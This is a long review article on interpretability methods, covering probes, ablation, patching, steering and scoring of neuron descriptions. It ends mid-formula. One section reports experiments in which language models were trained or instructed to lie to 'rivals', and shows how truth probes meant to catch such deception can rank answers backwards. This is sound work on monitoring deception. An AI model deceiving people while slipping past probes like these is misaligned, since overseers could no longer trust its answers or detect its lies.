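# Predictive accuracy and causal relevance as separate standards for explaining model internals

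## Two questions about an explanation: does it predict, and does the model use it?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, often billions of them, come from training on data rather than from a programmer. Anyone with access to the network can print these numbers, but doing so explains very little. Researchers therefore propose explanations in ordinary words, such as "this neuron responds to French text" or "this part of the network represents whether a statement is true."

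An explanation of a network's internals may help people predict what the network will compute. It may also identify something the network uses, so that changing it changes what the network does. Many researchers have treated good prediction as a sign of use, but it is a weak sign. Anyone judging an explanation needs to know which of these two properties the evidence supports.

### What there is to explain in a transformer

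Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream. Every layer adds its output to the stream, and later layers read from it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a "shared communication channel". Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens' streams, and a block of simple units called neurons, which processes one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final state of the stream into a score for every possible next token.

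The activation at a given place in a network is the set of numbers the network computes there while processing an input. A component is any part of the network in which a researcher can intervene, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. A direction also counts as a component. It is a unit vector in the space of activations that researchers treat as a possible representation of a concept, and projecting an activation onto it gives a single number. Researchers need directions because, as Millière and Buckner explain in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, a network can represent more features than it has neurons, so one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

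Layers add to the residual stream without overwriting it, so what an early layer writes tends to remain readable in later layers, whether or not any of them use it.

### The two standards

An explanation meets the predictive standard if people can use it to forecast activations or behaviour on inputs that were not used to find it. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that learns to predict a property from a model's activations. They run the model on labelled sentences, record the activations at one layer, fit the probe on some of them and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the accuracy is high, the property is decodable at that layer. The probe does not change how the model runs.

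An explanation meets the causal standard if intervening on the thing it names changes the model's behaviour in the way the explanation implies. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the standard measure of such a change, the indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, m is some measure of the output, z is the component, z₁ is the value z takes without intervention, and z₂ is the value the researcher imposes. A large effect supports an explanation only if it is the effect the explanation predicts. Suppose a researcher claims that a direction represents whether a statement is true. Reversing the activation along that direction should then change "true" answers to "false" ones. If the model produces gibberish instead, the result does not support the claim.

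Most causal tests use one of three interventions. Ablation replaces a component's activation with a value meant to carry no information about the input. Patching replaces it with the value the same component took on another input. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) studies the direction that separates one language from another inside a model, using formulas that are typical of the field. For an activation h and a direction d, steering computes h′ = h + c·d, where c sets the strength. Ablation computes h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d)d, where μ is a reference point. This removes the activation's deviation from μ along d and leaves everything orthogonal to d unchanged. The study also applies random directions of matched size, since any large enough push might disturb the output.

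In Millière and Buckner's example of patching, a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the researcher stores its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is", which normally yields "Berlin", but replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the France prompt. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component holds information about the country and the rest of the model uses it.

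A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if changing that component alone produces the behaviour. Patching can test for either. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), putting an activation from an altered input into a normal run tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and putting a normal activation into an altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. A component can be sufficient without being necessary, for example when a network keeps two copies of a fact and can work from either.

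### A network with three units

A toy network shows how the tests can give different results. Each input has a label s, which is +1 or −1 equally often. The first of the network's three units, h1, equals s. The second, h2, agrees with s on 90% of inputs, but nothing in the network uses it. The third, h3, is always 1. The output is h1 × h3, so it always equals the label.

| Unit | Accuracy of a probe for s | Output when the unit is set to zero | Output when the unit takes its value from an input with the opposite label |
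|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 100% | 0 on every input | Reversed |
| h2 | 90% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| h3 | 50% (chance) | 0 on every input | Unchanged |

A researcher who has only the probe results and has not looked at h1 could easily and wrongly conclude that the network keeps the label in h2, because h2 predicts the label well and predicts the network's output on 90% of inputs. Collecting more recordings would help only because the output follows h1 on the other 10%. If h2 always agreed with s, no number of recordings could distinguish the two units, and the researcher would need to intervene on the network.

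A researcher who relies on ablation alone makes a different mistake. Setting either h1 or h3 to zero makes the output 0 on every input, so the two units look equally important, but only h1 carries the label. Setting h3 to its mean would have made it look irrelevant, because it is 1 on every input and so is its mean. Patching distinguishes the two units. Replacing h1 with its value from an input with the other label reverses the output, while doing the same with h3 changes nothing. In the terms above, h1 is both necessary and sufficient, h3 is necessary but not sufficient, and h2 is neither.

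Steering h3 by adding −2 makes it −1, which reverses the output on every input, as one would expect if h3 carried the label. But −1 is an off-distribution activation, a value that h3 never takes on natural inputs, so the reversal shows only what the multiplication would do with that value. Of the three units, only h1 meets both standards for the claim that it carries the label and that the network uses it.

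Real models contain counterparts to h2 and h3. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) formally defines one for h2, the causally disconnected direction, which distinguishes between two prompts but has no effect on any later part of the model. The counterpart to h3 appears in LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in one layer's state for a short sentence are enormous, the largest about 10,000 times the median. These values hardly vary with the input, so a probe can learn little from them. Yet setting them to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text and cut its average score on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 69% to 37%. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated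 the test on a wider range of models and found that zeroing such values ruined some and barely affected others.

### Where the distinction came from

Neuroscientists faced this problem long before anyone probed a language model. They can record from a brain area and test what its activity predicts, or damage or silence the area and see what the animal can no longer do. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) did both in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, using monkeys that judged the direction of a moving pattern and answered with an eye movement. Activity in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) tracked the animals' choices well, with a choice probability of 0.70, where 0.5 means no relation. The choice probability for the middle temporal area (MT), which processes visual motion, was only 0.54. The researchers then silenced each area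 with a drug. Silencing MT cut the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%, but silencing LIP, the better predictor, had no measurable effect on their judgements.

LIP thus looked like h2. But in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced about one and a half times as much of the area, and their monkeys became biased against the choices that the silenced side normally serves. The bias faded over a few hundred trials although the neurons stayed silent, which suggests that other tissue had taken over the work. The researchers concluded that "causation does not imply necessity". We can be certain that nothing reads h2 in the toy network because its designer arranged it so. In a brain or a large model, if an ablation does no harm, the component may still have been in use and something else may have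 replaced it.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, give the name "decoder's dictum" to the inference from decoding to use. The dictum is that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, that is strong evidence of what the patterns represent. They argue that this is false, because a linear classifier will exploit any difference in the recordings, including differences that the brain does not use. In their best example, which used brain scans of people watching motion, a classifier identified the motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from the area that specialises in motion. Ranking the two regions by decoding accuracy would therefore have put the specialised area second.

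A similar dispute about image classifiers concerned selective units, which are neurons that respond much more to one class of image than to others. Early ablation experiments suggested that such units were no more important than unselective ones, and perhaps less. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objected that those experiments were wrong to measure overall accuracy, which barely changes when a network with 365 categories loses one of them. It found that highly selective units were crucial for their own classes. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) added that removing units one at a time cannot show whether a network needs selectivity at all.

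Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, therefore removed units in groups. For each class of image, they sorted a layer's units into sixteen equal groups by how selective the units were for the class and how active they were on average. They fitted a probe to each group, then set the group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking. Probes did best on the most selective groups, including groups that responded to everything except the class in question, but removing many of those groups did little damage. Across four networks, removing the group that was both most selective and most active did the most harm. In one layer of AlexNet, it lowered the class "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. Part of this pattern may come from the method, since setting a unit to zero changes an active unit more than a quiet one. For example, a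 unit that is silent for bookcases barely changes when it is set to zero on a picture of a bookcase, even if its silence is useful to a probe.

In work on language models, the argument was about whether a model uses the information it encodes. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from their simplest model with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for the same model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the model started with. When the starting vectors were random, accuracy fell to about 61% for both versions, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

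Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, uses the properties that probes find in its activations. They deleted every direction in which a linear probe could find a given property, then measured how well the model still predicted words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. A probe read fine-grained parts of speech with 90% accuracy, and deleting them reduced word-prediction accuracy to 12%, compared with 56% after deleting the same number of random directions. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with the drop in word-prediction accuracy. They note that the model may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so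 their null result applies to only one place in the network.

Prediction and causal effect still disagree in newer models, where a direction can do well on either test and poorly on the other. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a direction in one of Google's Gemma models that barely separates true statements from false ones, yet steering along it changes the model's answers. The direction's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one, is about 0.6, and guessing would give 0.5.

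In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started with an accurate truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. They broke the activations into sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which are learned directions of which only a few are active at once. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared on both lists. Ablating features that appeared on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. The larger effect of the shared features is not very surprising, since the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the answer. The 6% figure is more informative, because someone who trusted the probe's weights would have picked those features.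 The gap was also smaller, 12% compared with 8.5%, when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other.

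## Testing what a probe can read

A probe's accuracy depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the model. A poorly chosen test set or a weak comparison can make many properties look decodable, so researchers need to check even the modest claim that a property can be read from the activations.

### Building and scoring a probe

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The study follows the usual procedure, with more precautions than most.

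The researcher first decides which tokens and which layer to read. Many probes use the last token of the prompt, because attention can bring information there from the whole prompt. Tsatsos averaged the residual stream over the last eight tokens. Tsatsos tried every layer and kept the one that scored best in trials within the training data. Choosing the layer with the best score on the test prompts would have inflated the result, since the highest of several dozen noisy scores is partly due to luck.

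The examples should differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. Tsatsos used XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is not.

The probe itself is usually a logistic regression. It gives an activation x the score w·x + b and predicts "unsafe" when the score is above zero. Training finds the weights w and the offset b that minimise

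½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)))

where yᵢ is +1 for an unsafe prompt and −1 for a safe one. The sum is large when the probe gives training prompts the wrong score. The first term, called regularisation, keeps the weights small, and a smaller C strengthens it. Tsatsos used C = 1 after rescaling every coordinate of the activations to the same mean and spread. Each activation had at least 3,584 numbers, and there were only about 400 training prompts. With more numbers than examples, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of its training set perfectly, even a random one.

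Therefore, only scores on held-out data count, and the held-out prompts must differ from the training prompts in the relevant way, which here means their alarming words. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and the unsafe ones that share their alarming words, and always tested the probe on a group it had not been trained on. A random split would have put "kill" prompts in both the training and test sets.

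If 90% of the examples are safe, a classifier that calls everything safe has an accuracy of 90% but an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC ignores where the threshold lies, however, so anyone who intends to act on a probe's output needs to test the threshold too. Tsatsos's probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest and 0.67 to 0.84 on prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench. But a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

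### What the score has to beat

Guessing is the easiest baseline and usually the least informative. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a probe that identified with 63.6% accuracy which of ten emotions a text described, against 10% for guessing. But a classifier that saw only the words of the text reached 54.6%, and a probe on the model's initial word vectors reached 54.5%, so most of the first probe's improvement over guessing was possible before the model had done any processing.

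The same study retrained its probe on randomly shuffled labels, and the score was 10.6%. This baseline exposes faults in the procedure, such as choosing the best layer on the test data, which can lift the score above chance even when there is nothing to find. Repeating the shuffle also shows how much scores vary by chance. With 90 positive and 90 negative test examples, a probe with no predictive power will have an AUROC between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of cases. But shuffling destroys every relation between the inputs and the labels, including those that a simple word count would pick up, so beating this baseline proves little about the model.

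#### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk for part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word with one of 45 categories, such as noun or verb. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Nothing in a model's training would lead it to represent these tags, so a probe can produce them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

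On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and a small neural network scored 97.3%. On the random tags they scored 71.2% and 92.8%, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5. Cutting the neural network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points. Training on fewer examples and penalising large weights also raised selectivity, but dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, did not reliably do so. These results are a good reason to prefer linear probes, although the 71.2% score on random tags shows that they memorise too.

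Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because they can identify each word more easily from it.

Low selectivity does not always mean a bad probe, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads a property by training a prompt for the language model rather than a separate classifier. Its 74.5% accuracy on the random tags would have made it the least selective method in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations carry word identity, and a method that extracts it well will do well on the control task for that reason. Using control tasks to measure selectivity therefore wrongly assumes that all the accuracy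 on random tags comes from the probe.

#### Networks with random weights

Hewitt and Liang also ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network. A linear probe on the network's output tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, almost the same as a probe on ELMo's trained second layer. Random weights scramble the input but don't necessarily destroy the information in it, and a probe can learn to undo much of the scrambling.

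*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field has neglected this comparison. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The standard analysis had not corrected for the number of regions tested. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues found that a probe on BERT with random weights could predict better than chance whether film reviews were positive.

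Their remedy is a significance test. The researcher re-initialises the network B times, trains a probe on each random version, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks (B = 20), every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing at sentiment, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. On part-of-speech tagging, only the middle layers differed significantly. The smallest possible p with 20 networks is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer passes at the usual 5% level only if it beats all 20. A standard (Bonferroni) correction for testing twelve layers at once would require at least 239 random networks. The test may therefore have been too small to detect a real difference on sentiment, where the later layers did show a rising trend.

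It also matters which weights the researcher randomises. In a third experiment, on predicting the coordinates of places from their names, Méloux and colleagues kept the learned word vectors of a small model, Pythia-160M, and randomised only the layers above them. The trained model's last layers clearly beat this baseline, which is good evidence that those layers add something to what the word vectors contain. Randomising the whole network could not have shown this, because it would have removed the learned word vectors too.

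#### Classifiers that see only the text

A text-only classifier learns the same labels as the probe from the input's words, without access to the model. The common version uses TF-IDF, which counts how often each word occurs and gives more weight to rare words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) states that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only insofar as it beats both this classifier and always guessing the most common label. If the probe only ties with the text-only classifier, the model may still have the property, but the dataset cannot separate it from the words that go with it.

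How much a probe outperforms a classifier based on word counts depends heavily on the property. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), simple word-count classifiers identified malicious prompts with 84% to 100% accuracy and nearly matched the probes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that probes for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, beat TF-IDF by only 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC on a Gemma model and by 0.03 to 0.08 on a Llama model. Activations helped more with sentiment in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), where the probe scored 0.97 and TF-IDF 0.83, because classifiers based on word counts misclassify phrases such as "not bad". *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also reports a probe that significantly outperformed word statistics.

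The gap also depends on the test set. Tsatsos's probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest, whose design handicaps any method that relies on alarming words. On OR-Bench, the margin was only 0.03 for one model but still 0.20 for another. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not. They had therefore learned partly to detect the appearance of harm, which testing on XSTest alone would not have revealed.

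### Properties the model has no use for

None of these baselines tests whether the model needs the property. Ravichander and colleagues tested this with a training set of only past-tense sentences, keeping 69,652 of 392,702 sentence pairs. They built similar sets in which every subject, or every object, was singular. They also made sure that no word carrying a property appeared in both the probe's training and test data, so that memorising words could not explain the result.

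The probes recovered a property almost as well when it was useless for the task as when it was useful. In the simplest model, probes identified whether the subject was singular or plural with 75.7% accuracy when the model had been trained only on singular subjects, and 76.6% when it had been trained on an equally large set of ordinary pairs. Across four kinds of model and three properties, the largest gap was 2.6 percentage points.

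Since the pretrained word vectors supplied much of this information, Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task without them. They trained models to classify whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They also inserted the letter "c", which was irrelevant to the answer, at a random place in a random half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. It was less accurate on models with smaller internal states, which suggests that a network with spare capacity retains information it doesn't need for its task. Large language models have a great deal of spare capacity by this standard, so researchers should expect to decode many properties from them that play no part in the behaviour under study.

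### When two labels coincide

A probe can also score perfectly on held-out data and still measure something other than the property it is named for. This happens when two properties always agree in the data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the problem with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then a speaker who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Each prompt assigns a random letter to each value, and the model answers with a letter, so no letter consistently stands for 0 or 1.

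On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A probe trained on these trials to predict the truth therefore has the same weights as one trained to predict the prescribed answer. On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of A for the truth has an AUROC of 1 − A for the prescribed answer.

This matters for probes meant to detect deception, since researchers often have only honest behaviour to fit them on. Jayabahu shows that such a probe can score below chance on a model that deceives even though the model has neither hidden nor lost the truth. In the main experiment, Gemma-2-9B had learned the game so well through reinforcement learning that it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, so it ranked nearly all of them backwards.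 A probe fitted on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as its label, scored 1.000 on the same activations.

| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | AUROC on rival trials, probe fitted on allies only | AUROC on rival trials, probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained to deceive (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to deceive | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
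| Qwen2.5-14B, trained to deceive | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained, but gives every rival the same answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained, but gives every rival the same answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

Because of aliasing, we cannot tell from the ally trials which property a probe will follow elsewhere. The probe will not necessarily reverse, as the last two rows show.

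The second probe had about 700 training examples and the first about 350, so the extra data may explain part of the difference in their results. Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. The remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, which nobody has for a model that has not yet been caught deceiving. The experiment also does not show that aliasing caused the below-chance scores that other researchers have reported.

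A perfect score also shows less in this game because the prompt states the bit. A text-only classifier could probably find it from a phrase such as "set to 1", and the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model has to work out the bit. The prompt might say that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the bit is 1 if the first holds fewer. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but its score for an inferred bit stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers. At layers 8 and 16, probes could already read perfectly which queue was larger and whether the rule assigned 1 to the first queue holding more or fewer items. This suggests that the later probe was not simply working out the bit itself. However, the model in this version had been instructed to deceive, not trained to,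 and it gave allies the right answer only about three quarters of the time. Three attempts to train a model to play this version failed.

Refitting a probe for every new condition creates a related problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen differently worded instructions to deceive and fitted a new probe on the ally trials for each. The AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of the truth. A probe fitted only once, on a reference wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all fourteen. For one wording, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. Keeping one probe fixed is not always better, though, since a probe fitted on stated bits scored as low as 0.282 on inferred ones.

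### From readable to used

If a probe passes every check, a linear classifier can recover the property at one layer and position, on inputs like those in the test, and does so better than it could from the words alone or from an untrained network. Separating the labels rules out the rival explanations the researcher thought of, but there may be others. None of this is evidence that the model uses the property.

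Jayabahu tested whether the model uses what the probe reads by steering along the direction of the probe fitted on both kinds of trial. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, pushes of up to 8.6% of the residual stream vector's typical length produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any strength. Zero out of 1,000 gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the true rate, since (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. That bound applies to each of the eight conditions separately, and a bound covering all eight together would be about 0.5%. Pushes of up to 1.35 times the vector's typical length produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000.

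The model that was only instructed to deceive gave some truthful answers without steering, so steering could raise or lower the share of truthful answers. On rival trials where the true bit was 1, steering along this direction at layer 32 moved that share between 37% and 52%. The direction fitted on allies only, which had ranked the truth backwards, moved it between 16% and 93%, so the direction that predicted the truth better had less effect on the model's behaviour.

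This result does not extend to every layer or model. At layer 24, a strong enough push along either direction controlled the answer completely. In the Qwen model, pushing along the direction fitted on both kinds of trial, by about twice the vector's typical length, made 57% of answers truthful when the true bit was 1. These positive effects are still ambiguous because Jayabahu applied the same push on every trial, and a push that favours the answer "1" would also produce truthful answers whenever the true bit is 1.

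Jayabahu also removed the probe's direction, which left the model's behaviour unchanged. However, a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly, so the model may have been using what remained. Replacing the entire residual stream vector with one from an ally trial flipped the model's answers. Something at that position therefore affects the answer, but the replacement changes everything stored there, so it cannot show whether the probe reads the part that matters.

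## Scoring written descriptions of neurons and features

Researchers use probes to find a known property in a model's activations, but when they study an unfamiliar neuron, they first need to find out what it responds to. Even a small language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many to describe by hand, so researchers have other language models write the descriptions and score them. Most of these scores measure only how well a description predicts the neuron's activations. People who use the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit also need to know how those neurons affect the model's output.

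### Predicting activations from a description

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI developed the standard method and applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the steps in *Automated Interpretability*. The OpenAI researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. They gave GPT-4 examples from these texts, with the neuron's activation on each token, and it wrote a short description such as "color-related words". A second instance of GPT-4 then used only this description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of new text.

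The simulation score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predicted activations â over all tokens t:

r = Σₜ(aₜ − mean a)(âₜ − mean â) / √(Σₜ(aₜ − mean a)² · Σₜ(âₜ − mean â)²)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

A description's score depends on which texts are used to test it. Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random texts may contain no activations worth predicting. Bills and colleagues therefore also used a "top-and-random" set, in which half the texts activate the neuron strongly. Most neurons scored poorly even on these easier sets, with an average of 0.147 in layer 10, for example. OpenAI's announcement, which shares the paper's title, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that more than 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring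 0.8 or more. It also warns that even these descriptions might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe only a correlation.

### Running the model on predicted activations

Bills and colleagues also proposed a causal score, the ablation score. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL ran, and measured how far its next-token probabilities moved. They compared this with the movement caused by fixing the neuron at its mean:

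ablation score = 1 − E[D(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x))] / E[D(m(x, n = μ), m(x))]

Here m(x) is the model's normal output on text x, n is the neuron, s(x) is its predicted activation and μ is its mean activation. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The score is 1 if the predicted activations leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the mean.

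Bills and colleagues found the correlation a reasonable proxy for this score and mostly used it instead, which takes much less computation. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) studied the relationship more closely in ResNet-50, an image classifier, using changes in the classifier's loss in place of D. They found that the ablation score grew roughly with the square of the correlation. Descriptions from an earlier method had an average correlation of 0.19 and an ablation score of 0.02, while those from Oikarinen and Weng's best method scored 0.38 and 0.07.

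A short calculation explains this curve. A well-scaled prediction with correlation r has a typical error √(1 − r²) times that of always predicting the mean. If the change in loss is proportional to the error, the ablation score should be about 1 − √(1 − r²), which is close to r²/2 when r is small. For r = 0.377, the full formula gives 0.074, and Oikarinen and Weng measured 0.073.

The two scores therefore agree mainly because both depend on how accurately a description predicts activations. The ablation score is an improvement because it gives more weight to errors that matter to the output, but it does not test any claim about how the neuron affects the output. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might keep count of sentences. The description "full stops" would get a perfect ablation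 score in both cases. For a unit that no later part of the network uses, like h2 in the toy network, the ablation score is undefined because both divergences are zero.

### An audit of the highest-scoring descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each string fit the description.

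Neurons activated on 64% of the strings that fitted their descriptions (a precision of 0.64), but only 50% of the strings that activated them fitted the descriptions (a recall of 0.50). For example, a neuron described as responding to four-digit years activated on "1959" but not on "2003", and one described as responding to reflexive pronouns activated on "themselves" but not on "herself". The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56 for the correct pairs and zero when descriptions were paired with random neurons, so the descriptions did contain real information.

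Across the 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1. Every neuron in the sample had scored between 0.8 and 1, and in such a narrow range even a useful score may not correlate with F1. The result does show that the difference between 0.85 and 0.95 is not enough reason to prefer one description over another. Huang and colleagues also counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, which is a strict standard for descriptions written from a neuron's strongest activations.

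#### Why the score misses descriptions that are too broad

Huang and colleagues explain the high scores with the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as activating on "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", so the description predicts them correctly, and the mistake can affect the score only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a fraction q of the texts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance of this is 1 − (1 − q)⁵, or about 5q when q is small. If one text in a thousand contains it, the description would get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time. If the test strings were drawn from the description instead, about half would contain "2001", and the precision would be about 0.5.

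Bills and colleagues knew that many descriptions were too broad, and they credit Leo Gao with noticing it first. The weakness in the simulation score comes from the texts, not from the use of correlation. The texts include almost no near misses, meaning strings that fit the description but leave the neuron inactive. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) ran two sanity checks on 18 metrics, removing correct labels for a concept in one and adding wrong labels in the other. Correlation was one of only five metrics to pass both.

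Sampling top activations also hides what a neuron does when it is less active. Oikarinen and Weng set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured the effect on every image in a test set. On average, the 100 images that activated a channel most (0.2% of the set) accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. One channel responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dogs at lower ones, and descriptions based on the top images missed the dogs. ResNet-50 is an image classifier, and these shares may differ in language models.

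### Choosing neurons to change

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that affect the model's answers. They chose common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which cover about 27% of the descriptions. They built tasks that depend on these concepts, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". They then replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from another prompt (an interchange intervention) and counted how often the model gave the other prompt's answer.

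They selected neurons in three ways: at random, by the score of the neuron's description if it mentions the concept, and by how strongly the neuron's activations correlated with the concept's tokens in the test prompts. Selecting by description worked about as well as selecting at random, except for numbers, where it did somewhat better. Selecting by token correlation worked far better on every task. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect of replacing the whole layer.

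The test may demand more than the descriptions claim. A neuron that responds equally to every year fits the description "years" perfectly, but replacing its value for 2023 with its value for 2000 changes nothing. However, the neurons selected by token correlation succeeded on the same test. The correlation method had the advantage of using the test prompts themselves, so it measured each neuron's behaviour on the relevant inputs, including the tokens on which the neuron should be inactive. Neither method found a neuron that could change an answer by itself.

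Both methods are correlational because they choose neurons without using an intervention, but only one reliably found neurons with causal effects. Researchers therefore cannot dismiss a measure just because it is observational, or trust it just because it predicts activations well. Determining which measures find causal units in a given model and task requires an intervention.

#### What correlation can establish about SAE features

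Researchers often choose sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in the same way. They rank the features by how closely their activations follow some behaviour, then ablate the best ones or steer with them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared such rankings with the first-order effect of an intervention, which they call its attribution:

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

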